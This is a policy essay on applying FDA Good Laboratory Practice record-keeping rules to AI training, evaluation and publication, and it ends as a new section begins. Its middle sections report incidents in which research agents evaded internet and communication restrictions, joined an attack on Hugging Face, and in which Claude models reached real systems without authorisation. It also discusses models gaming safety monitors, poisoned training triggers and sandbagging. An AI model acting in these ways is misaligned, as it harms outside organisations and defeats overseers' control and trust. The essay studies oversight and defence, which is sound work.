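Suppose the training plan contained 300 choices, each supported by a study the size of the refusal experiment, which had 59 runs. Tracing them all would add 17,700 runs. If each of those studies relied on five earlier ones of the same size, the next step back would add 88,500, and the one after that 442,500, more than the company made in the quarter. Real studies overlap, so the count would eventually stop growing, but by then the boundary would include most of the runs the company had ever made and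 save little record-keeping.

GLP avoids this by starting from the test article. The toxicologist has to know exactly what went into the rats, but not how the chemists found it or how many other compounds they tried. An AI company could treat a fixed version of a model in the same way. It would take a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and record the system prompt, safety filters and tools used with them. Tracing would cover only tests of that version. If anyone changed that version after testing, the results would no longer describe what the company was about to release.

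Small changes are common, so someone has to decide which ones create a new article. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, but leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. This is practical, though it lets the company decide when its own tests no longer apply.

This approach would exempt the refusal experiment. If its unfair regrading led the company to choose a poor data mixture, tests of the finished model should show that the model refuses too little or too much. The tests that the rules cover protect a drug company from a bad screen in the same way.

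The comparison has a serious weakness, because a model's history can change what a test of it means, whereas two batches of a chemical with the same composition affect a rat the same way whatever their history. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a safety test also appeared in the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. The finished model complies with 4 of those 400 and with 24 of the other 600. Its overall compliance rate is 2.8%, under the limit of 3%. But customers will mostly send requests that the model has never seen, and its rate on those is 4%. Someone has to compare the test with the training data to discover this.

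Other facts about training matter in a similar way. If the company used a safety monitor's output as a training signal, the model may have learned to satisfy the monitor rather than to behave well, so a clean report from that monitor is weaker evidence that it behaves well. If an attacker slipped in training examples that teach the model to respond harmfully to a rare phrase, ordinary tests are unlikely to include that phrase.

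FDA's GLP rule requires the laboratory or the sponsor to establish the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the test article and to document how it was made, but not to document the research that led to it. The same compromise would suit a model. The company would record what went into the final training: the data, the sources of reward, the order of the stages and any later adjustments. It would not have to document the thousands of experiments that led to those choices.

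The claims in the decision document can settle the remaining cases. If the company relies on a refusal test, the document should also state that the test requests were not in the training data, and the reviewer can trace that statement to the search that checked it. If the document includes the claim that a particular data mixture makes the model safer, the record-keeping rules cover the experiment behind the mixture, and the refusal experiment would get the scrutiny it lacked. The rules don't cover that experiment if the company relies only on tests of the finished model.

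This limit seems reasonable, but it is less secure than GLP's because it assumes that people know which facts about training affect what a test result means. Toxicologists have had a century to learn which impurities matter, whereas AI researchers are still finding out which facts do. When a test gives a strange result, a reviewer could at least use the logs of exempt training research to look further back.

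### Training, internal use and release

Release is the most visible of several decisions a company makes about a model. Pistillo cites a measure in the Code of Practice under which a company should continue to develop a model, use it or make it available only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. These decisions are often months apart, and the company has different things to test at each.

| Decision | What the company can test | A claim it might rely on |
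|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Smaller models, earlier versions and the training environment | Agents in training cannot reach the internet |
| Use the model internally | The version that staff will use, with its permissions | A monitor would notice if the model altered an evaluation |
| Release the model | The version that customers will get | The model complies with fewer than 3% of harmful requests |

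Decisions about training are the hardest to fit to GLP because the test article does not exist yet. OpenAI discussed these decisions in a September 2026 paper on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. Before training starts, much of the evidence must concern the setting: whether the sandbox can contain the model, whether the monitors work and who can stop the run. Those tests involve few runs, so a company could apply the full duties to them with little effort. Predictions of the model's capabilities are less certain because they come from smaller models or from versions that training will soon replace.

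Record-keeping rules that apply only to release decisions would not cover OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, or its later decision to resume. If the case for resuming is that new controls would stop a similar attack, the runs that tested those controls are as decision-relevant as any test before a release.

The rules have to separate decisions about whether to train from decisions about how to train, or the full duties will again apply to everything. The people who received the refusal summary were choosing a data mixture, which is a question of how to train. Companies make such choices constantly, and most can be checked later by testing the finished model. The full duties should apply when someone decides that it is safe to begin or continue training, because a mistake at that point may cause problems before there is a finished model to test.

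Internal use has no obvious starting date. A model may go to one team in March and to most of the company by May without anybody making a formal decision. Both states deal with this by asking for regular summaries, and Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, periodically instead of only at a launch. A schedule suits gradual adoption better than a single approval. A company could freeze the list of claims every three months, trace them and have a named person sign. It could add a review whenever the model gets an important new permission, such as the ability to change evaluation code.

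In one respect, internal use deserves stricter records than release, because the model may produce the evidence for later decisions. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and that some companies already test for it in the models they release. The ability matters most inside the company, where the model works on its successors. Suppose a faulty test leads a company to let a model write graders in March. The safety results for the next model may then be wrong in September, and a reviewer who examines only the September document might never learn why.

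Covering all three decisions would take more work than covering release alone, but would still be feasible. The company might carry out one review for release, four a year for internal use and one a week during six months of training, for a total of 31. At 54 hours each, as in the worked example, these would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A company that runs thousands of agents could staff ten times as much. A bigger problem is that the procedure sorts runs by the decisions their results support, so it does not address a run that causes harm while it is still going.

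## Drawing the line by safety relevance

A company that wants its rules to cover harmful runs might apply them to all research that bears on safety, whatever decision it supports. The company could then classify studies before they start, without waiting for a decision document and tracing which studies it relied on. But a study can bear on safety in three ways. It can measure a safety property, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Running it can cause harm, for instance if the model under test attacks a real computer. An error in its result can also lead to harm later, because somebody relies on it. Many studies bear on safety in only one of these ways, so the company has to specify which ones its rules cover.

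### Four experiments under three meanings

Suppose one company has four experiments planned:

- Refusal experiment. An agent compares three mixtures of training data, as before.
- Break-in test. A new model, with its usual safeguards switched off, tries to break into simulated computers.
- Software test. A model attempts programming tasks that would take a person days. The company will use a low score to argue that the model could not sabotage its research.
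- Tool training. A training run rewards a model for finishing office tasks with software tools.

| Experiment | Measures a safety property? | Could running it cause harm? | Could an error in the result lead to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal experiment | Yes | Very little | Little, if the company tests the finished model |
| Break-in test | Yes | Yes, if the model reaches real computers | Yes, the company may choose safeguards that are too weak |
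| Software test | No, it measures ability | Little, in a sealed environment | Yes, the model may be more capable of sabotage than the company thinks |
| Tool training | No | Yes, if the model misuses its tools | Little, if the company tests the finished model |

Only the break-in test is safety-relevant in every sense. The refusal experiment would also count if the company defined safety relevance by what a study measures, tool training if it used the danger of running the study, and the software test if it used the danger of a wrong result.

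What a study measures is the easiest of these to check, since the title usually states it, but it makes the worst rule. Researchers who study safety would have to do the paperwork, while their colleagues could train more capable agents without any. A team could also avoid the rule by describing a refusal study as a study of how well models follow instructions. By contrast, when OpenAI was restarting research in August 2026 that it had paused for security reasons, it moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure environments first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

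### Tests of whether something works

In 1979, FDA had to decide which tests of medical devices counted as safety tests. The preamble to its rule had left out diagnostic products and devices that do not touch the patient, and someone asked the agency to elaborate. FDA accepted that the failure of such a device, or of an implant, is a safety hazard. But it ruled that reliability tests are "functionality tests, not safety tests", so GLP does not apply to them. It ruled the same way on tests of whether a critical device fails safely.

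GLP covers implants that may irritate tissue or leak something toxic into it. For a pacemaker, it would cover a study of whether the casing inflames the chest but not a test of whether the device times its pulses correctly, even though a timing fault might kill a patient sooner. FDA was in effect using "safety" to mean a material's effects on the body.

Even then, whether GLP applied could depend on how a company used the material. FDA considered an enzyme that cleans soft contact lenses. If the manufacturer uses the enzyme to make the lenses, a test for traces of it falls under manufacturing rules. If the company sells it for people to clean their own lenses, GLP covers the safety studies.

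The software test resembles a functionality test because it measures whether a model can do a job. It becomes relevant to safety when a developer uses the score in a safety case, which can depend partly on what a model cannot do. In one of its risk documents, Anthropic cites a model's limited ability on long software tasks as part of its evidence that the model has limited ability to act as an agent. Anthropic also considers in that document whether sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could distort the results.

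A fault in a test of this kind is dangerous when it makes the score too low. Suppose the company would worry about sabotage if a model completed at least 10% of the long software tasks, and the model completes 6 of 100. If 45 of the tasks were impossible because the test environment lacked a piece of software, the model completed 6 of the 55 possible tasks, or about 11%. The company would have wrongly concluded that the model was below the threshold. A high score from a careless test would still be a useful warning, for the reason FDA gave when it focused GLP on studies offered in support of an application.

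An AI company needs records good enough to show that a model failed because the tasks were too hard for it, so it should not copy FDA's exemption for functionality tests. If the company cites the model's score in a decision document, anyone tracing back from that document would reach the software test, even if no one had called that test a safety study. A rule based on the danger of a wrong result and a rule based on decision-relevant runs would therefore cover much the same studies here.

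### The hazards of running a study

FDA designed GLP to make study data trustworthy, not to control the danger of carrying out a study. In its 1979 answers, the agency makes the sponsor ultimately responsible for a study's "quality and integrity" in this sense. Tidy working habits may prevent some accidents, but a laboratory could perform every GLP duty while testing a poison, let some of it escape, and still have a valid study with excellent records. FDA also ruled that GLP does not cover tests of whether the bacteria used to produce a test article can cause disease.

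Toxicologists can separate the two problems because their test animals don't try to get into places outside the study, whereas some models under evaluation have tried to access systems outside their test environment.

OpenAI's incident began while the company was training several research models in May and June 2026. It had disabled internet access and communication between agents in many of the training environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways round both restrictions and first messaged each other on 12 May. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations soon afterwards.

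Those evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, based the report on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement two days later.

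The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious incident, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

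Anthropic and its testing partner had believed these models had no internet access, and had told the models so. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a different case, in which a Claude model that it had deliberately given internet access took a series of unauthorised actions online. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and wants the companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

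### Would a deployment rule have covered these runs?

A rule that covered only evidence for deployment would have applied to some of these runs. OpenAI ran its July evaluations partly to decide which safeguards its models needed for deployment, and the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. But an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the attack. Whether the rule covered that model's runs would depend on how far it extended to internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk processes to models deployed externally "and in some cases internally". Under a rule with a similar scope, OpenAI could run the same test on two models in the same week and need full records for only one.

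The rule would not have covered the training runs of May and June. Nobody was going to cite them as evidence that a model was safe to release, and someone tracing records back from a release document would not ordinarily have reached them. Yet they contained the earliest signs of the behaviour, about eight weeks before the attack.

Reviewing the records was a bigger problem than missing records, though. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and its data lacked only a small fraction of the relevant activity. It had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Anthropic had also kept its transcripts, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that, apart from some high-risk evaluations, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them.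 A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six.

Once Anthropic had a reason to search everything, it found all three incidents within two days. That is a strong argument for logging every run and keeping the transcripts, even for runs that don't seem relevant to any decision.

A fuller set of GLP duties would have added little. If Anthropic had required a signed protocol for each evaluation, somebody would have signed, in good faith, a false statement that the model had no internet access. Independent inspection is one GLP duty that would transfer well, since an inspector might have caught the mistake by testing the connection. But periodic inspections are not enough for a dangerous run, which needs a sealed environment, continuous monitoring, and somebody with the authority to stop it.

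### Scoring risk with VITAL

Sealed environments and live monitoring cost money, so a company has to decide which runs need them. It could grade the risk of each agent instead of sorting runs into dangerous and safe. A detailed scheme of this kind comes from drug development, where companies have begun to use agents to plan and manage clinical trials. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, developed it from 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

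VITAL starts with a base score, A, for how much an agent can do by itself. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations scores 5 or 6, and one that carries out actions approved in advance scores 7. At 8 the agent plans its own steps towards a goal, at 9 it weighs competing goals, and at 10 it changes its own behaviour over time. The assessor then multiplies the base score by three factors:

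R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

The reversibility factor is 1 if an action is easy to undo, 1.25 in intermediate cases and 1.5 if it is hard to undo. The transparency factor uses the same three values for how easy the action is to understand. The patient factor is 1 for no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 for an indirect effect, 1.5 if the agent may affect who can join a trial, and 3 for direct care or any safety-critical action. A total score below 5 is Low, at least 5 but below 10 is Moderate, at least 10 but below 20 is High, 20 to 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical.

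One of the four worked examples is an agent that helps design a trial by trading off cost, speed, statistical power and the burden on patients. Its base score is 9, and each of its three factors is 1.5. The total is 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.375 (rounded to 30.4 in the paper), which puts the agent in the Very High class.

Because VITAL multiplies its factors, an agent that could cause serious harm can still get a low score if its base score is low. An agent that looks up a dose for a nurse might score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which is Low, though a wrong dose could kill. VITAL therefore sets a minimum class based on the patient factor. A factor of 1.5 makes the agent at least High, and a factor of 3 makes it at least Very High. If the factor is 3 and the base score is 7 or more, the agent is Critical. The dose-lookup agent therefore moves up three classes, from Low to Very High.

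VITAL includes autonomy, which the two factors in FDA's draft guidance leave out, so it is more useful for assessing agents. It also scores a system in a particular use rather than each run, so an AI company could score an agent once, apply the result to thousands of runs, and score it again when someone changes its tools, model or purpose.

Nobody has yet shown that the scores work. Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers "illustrative and not empirically derived". They chose the factors to spread the examples across the classes, then recalculated with factors closer to 1 to test how much the classes depended on that choice.

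| What the agent does | Original factors | Factors closer to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys a disease and its treatments | 10.0, High | 8.8, Moderate |
| Recommends hospitals for a trial | 6.9, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
| Suggests how to rescue slow recruitment | 11.7, High | 8.0, Moderate |
| Compares trial designs | 30.4, Very High | 17.6, High |

Three of the four agents dropped a class, although the highest- and lowest-ranked agents kept their places. None changed class when the factors were slightly larger. With the original factors, the survey agent is exactly on a boundary (8 × 1.25 = 10), so an assessor who gave it a base score of 7.5 instead of 8 would have put it in the Moderate class. VITAL allows such half-steps when an agent falls between two levels. AstraZeneca and IQVIA plan to test the framework on three to five systems for 12 to 18 months and may measure, among other things,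 how often independent assessors choose the same class.

Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that other fields could replace the patient factor with one for their own kind of harm, if they also reset the thresholds. Scoring a break-in test with the original thresholds roughly illustrates the difficulty. The model plans its own steps, so its base score is 8. If the assessor trusts the sandbox, every factor is 1 and the total stays at 8, which is Moderate. If the assessor thinks the model might reach a stranger's computers, harm is hard to undo (1.5) and the consequence is severe (3), which raises the total to 36, or Critical. The scores differ only because of what the assessor believes about the sandbox, and Anthropic was wrong about its partner's sandbox.

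VITAL's instructions favour the higher score. Assessors are supposed to rate risk before they give credit for controls, and to count what an agent could plausibly do if a control failed. Companies could adopt that principle without using any of VITAL's numbers.

### Checking before the run starts

A score like VITAL's still depends on judgement. Other triggers for stricter treatment are facts that software can check before a run starts, such as whether it has network access.

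| Trigger | How to check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Try to connect from inside the environment | Access that the model gains during the run |
| Tools | Read the list of permissions | Harmful answers from a model without tools |
| Compute | Read the budget for the job | Short runs of a capable model |
| Model capability | Look up the model's latest test results | A new model that nobody has tested properly |
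| Subject of the study | Ask whether it measures a safety property | Capability tests and most training runs |
| Danger of the run | Ask a reviewer | Hazards the reviewer does not expect |
| Danger of a wrong result | Ask who will rely on it | Uses nobody has thought of yet |

OpenAI has moved from triggers based on judgement towards ones based on tool use and model capability. Before the July attack, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its best models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended the requirement to everything Astra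 does with tools.

These triggers are harder to argue with. A researcher in a hurry may sincerely believe that a run is harmless, and an agent that describes its own experiment could make it sound harmless, but neither changes whether the run's permission list includes a web browser. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers made this kind of mistake when they wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Testing a model's character beforehand is not reliable either. Anthropic found that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

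The network check has to test the actual connection, because Anthropic's runs would have passed a check of the declared setting. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. OpenAI's training runs are a harder case because the agents obtained a connection later, so even a test of the actual connection might have found none at the start.

A trigger based on tool use is too broad for agent-run research because it covers nearly all of it. The models in the refusal experiment have no tools, but the agent that trains and grades them constantly writes and runs code. This is probably why OpenAI combines tool use with a capability threshold for most models.

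Capability is an awkward trigger for evaluations because companies run them partly to learn what a model can do. Until it has the results, a company could treat a new model as at least as capable as its strongest predecessor. Training compute is a weaker guide, since a threshold like California's 10²⁶ operations picks out large models but cannot distinguish a dangerous run of such a model from a harmless one. A limit on how long each agent may keep trying looks more promising, because OpenAI found that agents using an exceptional amount of reasoning accounted for most of the incident.

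The two companies' findings suggest that it is also worth checking whether a task is possible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in its July evaluation. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now advises its partners to confirm that a challenge has a solution before they give it to a model. This check would not remove every unsolved task, since the hardest legitimate problems are also unsolved when a company first uses them, but the company could use it to mark runs on those tasks for closer monitoring.

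A company cannot simply monitor everything to the same standard. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, compared with less than 1% for automatic capture in Souza and colleagues' test. If a quarter of a company's inference (the computing it uses to run its models) met the triggers, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The system runs continuously, so it can catch some of what a check at the start would miss. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

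Triggers of this kind would not identify the software test as important. The test can run offline, on a modest budget, with a model the company already knows well, and still produce a score that is too low. A reviewer has to judge what the company would wrongly believe if the score were mistaken, and what it would do as a result. This requires knowing what the score is for, so the reviewer should make the judgement when the study's plan is approved. The software that starts the job should check network access and tools.

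## Drawing the line at publication

A reviewer must know who will rely on a score to judge the danger of getting it wrong, and often nobody knows that when a study starts. Publication is easier to identify. Under a publication rule, agents would need only automatic logs until somebody offered a result to readers outside the laboratory. The laboratory would then have to give those readers full records of the work, and a named person would have to accept responsibility for it.

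GLP does not draw its line at publication, which is not among the four conditions in FDA's definition. A company can publish an exempt study in a journal without bringing it under GLP, and a covered study stays covered even if nobody outside the company and FDA ever reads it. A publication rule for machine learning would therefore adopt GLP's duties but use a different test for which studies they apply to.

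### Why publication is an attractive trigger

Other people build on published results quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from it. The people who wrote those papers had no access to OpenAI's logs, and they would have wasted their time if the disproof had been wrong.

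Publication is also easier to date than the start of internal use, because journals record when a paper arrives and public repositories timestamp every upload.

The exception is a company that announces a result but withholds the evidence. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct first, which is as good a reason to hold back the announcement as the manuscript. The rule would work better if it applied to any public claim, including one in a press release.

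### What the rule would miss

Neither the refusal experiment nor the software test with the misleadingly low score was meant for publication. Both could influence how a company trains or deploys a model without triggering the rule. A company could also limit its duties by leaving things out of its publications. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

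The burden would also fall on the wrong laboratories. The rule would cover nearly all of a university group's work, because the group hopes to publish almost everything it does, while an AI company could avoid most of the record-keeping by leaving its research unpublished.

Much of the research the rule did cover would be harmless. For example, one of OpenAI's August results concerns how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. FDA's figures imply 72 hours of paperwork for a covered study. At that rate, the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October would require about 52,000 hours of paperwork, or some 31 working years. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on the average result.

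Duties that begin at publication may also lead people to publish less or to hide what an agent did. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, although 70% of journals required disclosure. Nobody knows how many of the other papers should have disclosed something, but 0.1% is hard to believe as the true share. The paper attributes the low rate to incentives, since a researcher who discloses risks stigma and uncertain liability and gains nothing. Requiring researchers who disclose AI use to keep a large file of records would make this worse, unless the same rule applied to work done by people.

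### Who answers for an agent's paper

Authors already accept some responsibility when they publish, and medical journals have ruled out assigning that responsibility to software. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors updated its guidelines to state that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, also updated its guidance on AI and authorship that year. Policies on AI-written text at the time ranged from requiring disclosure to banning it.

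Lu and colleagues observe that excluding the software leaves a person accountable for work that he or she may not have directed or checked. They distinguish four levels of involvement. An idea-originator supplies the question and doesn't claim to have verified how the agent answered it. A co-director steers the agent at identifiable points. An endorser has reviewed the output and accepts responsibility for its quality. A full author has verified all of it. GLP sign-off would need at least an endorser, and the researcher who forwarded the refusal summary was closer to an idea-originator.

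She could not count on a conference to find what she had missed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Organisers have had to deal with fully automated papers case by case. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR, another large conference, in 2025. The organisers gave permission and told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had standards for disclosure.

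Such rules apply only to work submitted to a journal or conference. OpenAI posted its October manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI estimated the computing, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company published neither the prompts nor the model's name.

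### Grading the human contribution

Lu and colleagues think that publication has always certified both that the knowledge holds and that a human produced it. They would have reviewers judge these separately. In the first layer of their framework, reviewers would ask the usual questions about methods, evidence and statistics, in the same way for people and machines. In the second, they would ask whether the best automated research system available at the time of submission could have made the contribution. They would then give one of three grades.

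- Category A: an automated system could have reached the question from the existing literature.
- Category B: the work needed human judgement at identifiable stages that such systems handle poorly.
- Category C: framing the question took a leap against the field's consensus that such systems cannot yet make reliably.

In one of their examples, from chip design, an agent does Category A work: it adds a language model to a published search algorithm, measures the result and reports that the search is faster. A researcher then notices that part of the gain is false, because the language model sometimes fails to apply a constraint and rules out valid designs. Noticing this and proposing a check is Category B. Their example of Category C is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which left out a component that most of the field thought essential.

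The grades describe the kind of thinking a paper required, and a Category A paper can be more useful than a Category C one. Journals would reserve slots for the best fully automated research on problems editors chose, to give reviewers a point of comparison. An independent body would rerun the benchmark, perhaps every quarter. A grade would stand even after the systems improved, but anyone could challenge it by running the best system on the evidence available when the paper was submitted.

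So far the only test is a dry run on two invented submissions. In one, an automated system reads 50 papers, picks a question and investigates it, and the result is graded Category A. In the other, the question comes from an earlier workshop abstract, and the grade depends on whether the abstract contained a routine question or reported a real anomaly. Lu and colleagues declared both submissions sound, so there were no flaws for the first layer to detect. No reviewers took part, and it is not known whether two reviewers would give the same paper the same grade.

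For record-keeping, the first layer matters most, and the framework leaves it much as it is. Lu and colleagues deliberately rely on what a reviewer can see in the finished work, so that nobody has to trust the author. But as Waks and Glocker argued, a reviewer who has only the finished package cannot tell what should have been in it. Peer review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Lu and colleagues consider a mistaken Category C grade harmless to knowledge because the work is valid anyway, but that holds only if the first layer's judgment of validity was correct.

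Separating the two judgements is still useful for a publication rule, because a dispute over credit need not delay a result that others can check. Some results are far easier to check than others.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American.

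Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Readers have to follow the arguments for the rest themselves. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one that Lean had verified.

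The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the error, but either could find it by reading the proof, without the prompt, the failed attempts or the model's settings.

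A machine-checked proof needs even fewer of these. Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers such as Lean as the best way to check an agent's work, above software tests and physical measurements, with human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom. If an agent tests 4,000 changes to a model that make no difference, about 200 will look like improvements at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it tries to prove 4,000 false statements and the checker works properly, none will pass. A reader of the first study therefore has to know about all 4,000 attempts, whereas a reader of a valid proof can ignore the failures.

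But Lean checks only the formal statement it is given, and a person has to make sure that this statement matches the claim in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. A named mathematician's signature would be useful here, because comparing the formal statement with the paper's claim is a well-defined task that one person can do.

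A valid proof doesn't settle who deserves credit, either. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller said that OpenAI's August result on packing balls depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his without properly citing it. A log of the papers the model had looked up might help with such a dispute, but it could not show what the model had learned in training.

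The failures do matter if OpenAI uses the manuscripts as evidence of what its model can do, because that is an empirical claim. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because a family may contain answers to several problems and OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

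### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no equivalent of Lean. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further money for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed to handle. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

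The graders rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after trying only a few from inside the model. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the numbers, but the conclusion would have been no better supported.

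David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, thought its results clearly came from "post hoc choices". Someone who read only the paper could not tell whether the agent had changed its plans honestly or had searched for something presentable. The team could tell because it had read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and it found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Its timeline also showed that the first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

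The reviewers did not need any of this to reject the papers, because the faults were visible in the text. Records would have mattered more if the papers had looked convincing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. OpenAI picked what to publish from thousands of attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues graded whatever the agents produced, so the contrast between the two does not show whether agents are better at mathematics than at machine learning. OpenAI's manuscripts and the two papers differ in how much a reader can check without help from the laboratory.

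| Published claim | What an outsider can check | What the laboratory should add |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Every logical step, by computer | A named person's confirmation that the formal statement matches the paper |
| Theorem without one | Every step, slowly and with expert knowledge | A note of who has checked the proof and how thoroughly |
| Machine-learning result | The reported numbers, given the code, data and enough computing | The plan, all attempts, the scoring rule and any changes to them |
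| Claim about what a model can do | Individual successes | All the problems tried, the prompts and any human help |

A publication rule applied this way would require much less work for mathematics. If each of OpenAI's 372 families has one main result, about 156 of those results have Lean proofs. A mathematician who spent an hour on each could compare their formal statements with the papers in about four working weeks. Machine-learning papers would still need most of the records that GLP would require.

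A laboratory that logs every run can assemble nearly all of those records when it decides to publish, except a plan that someone approved in advance. A publication rule could borrow FDA's word "intended" and cover studies that someone intends to publish, but agents can turn an idle question into a finished manuscript before anyone intends to publish it. The only advance plan would then be the agent's own timestamped one, if the laboratory had required one.

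## When an exempt result is later used as evidence

An agent's unpublished answer to an idle question can also end up supporting a decision to release a model. Any rule based on purpose has this difficulty, because people decide what a study is for before they know its results. Toxicologists often face it. A range-finding study, run only to choose doses, may reveal unexpected liver damage, and a university group that has never dealt with the FDA may publish a finding about a drug that a company wants to sell.

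### What a company must tell FDA

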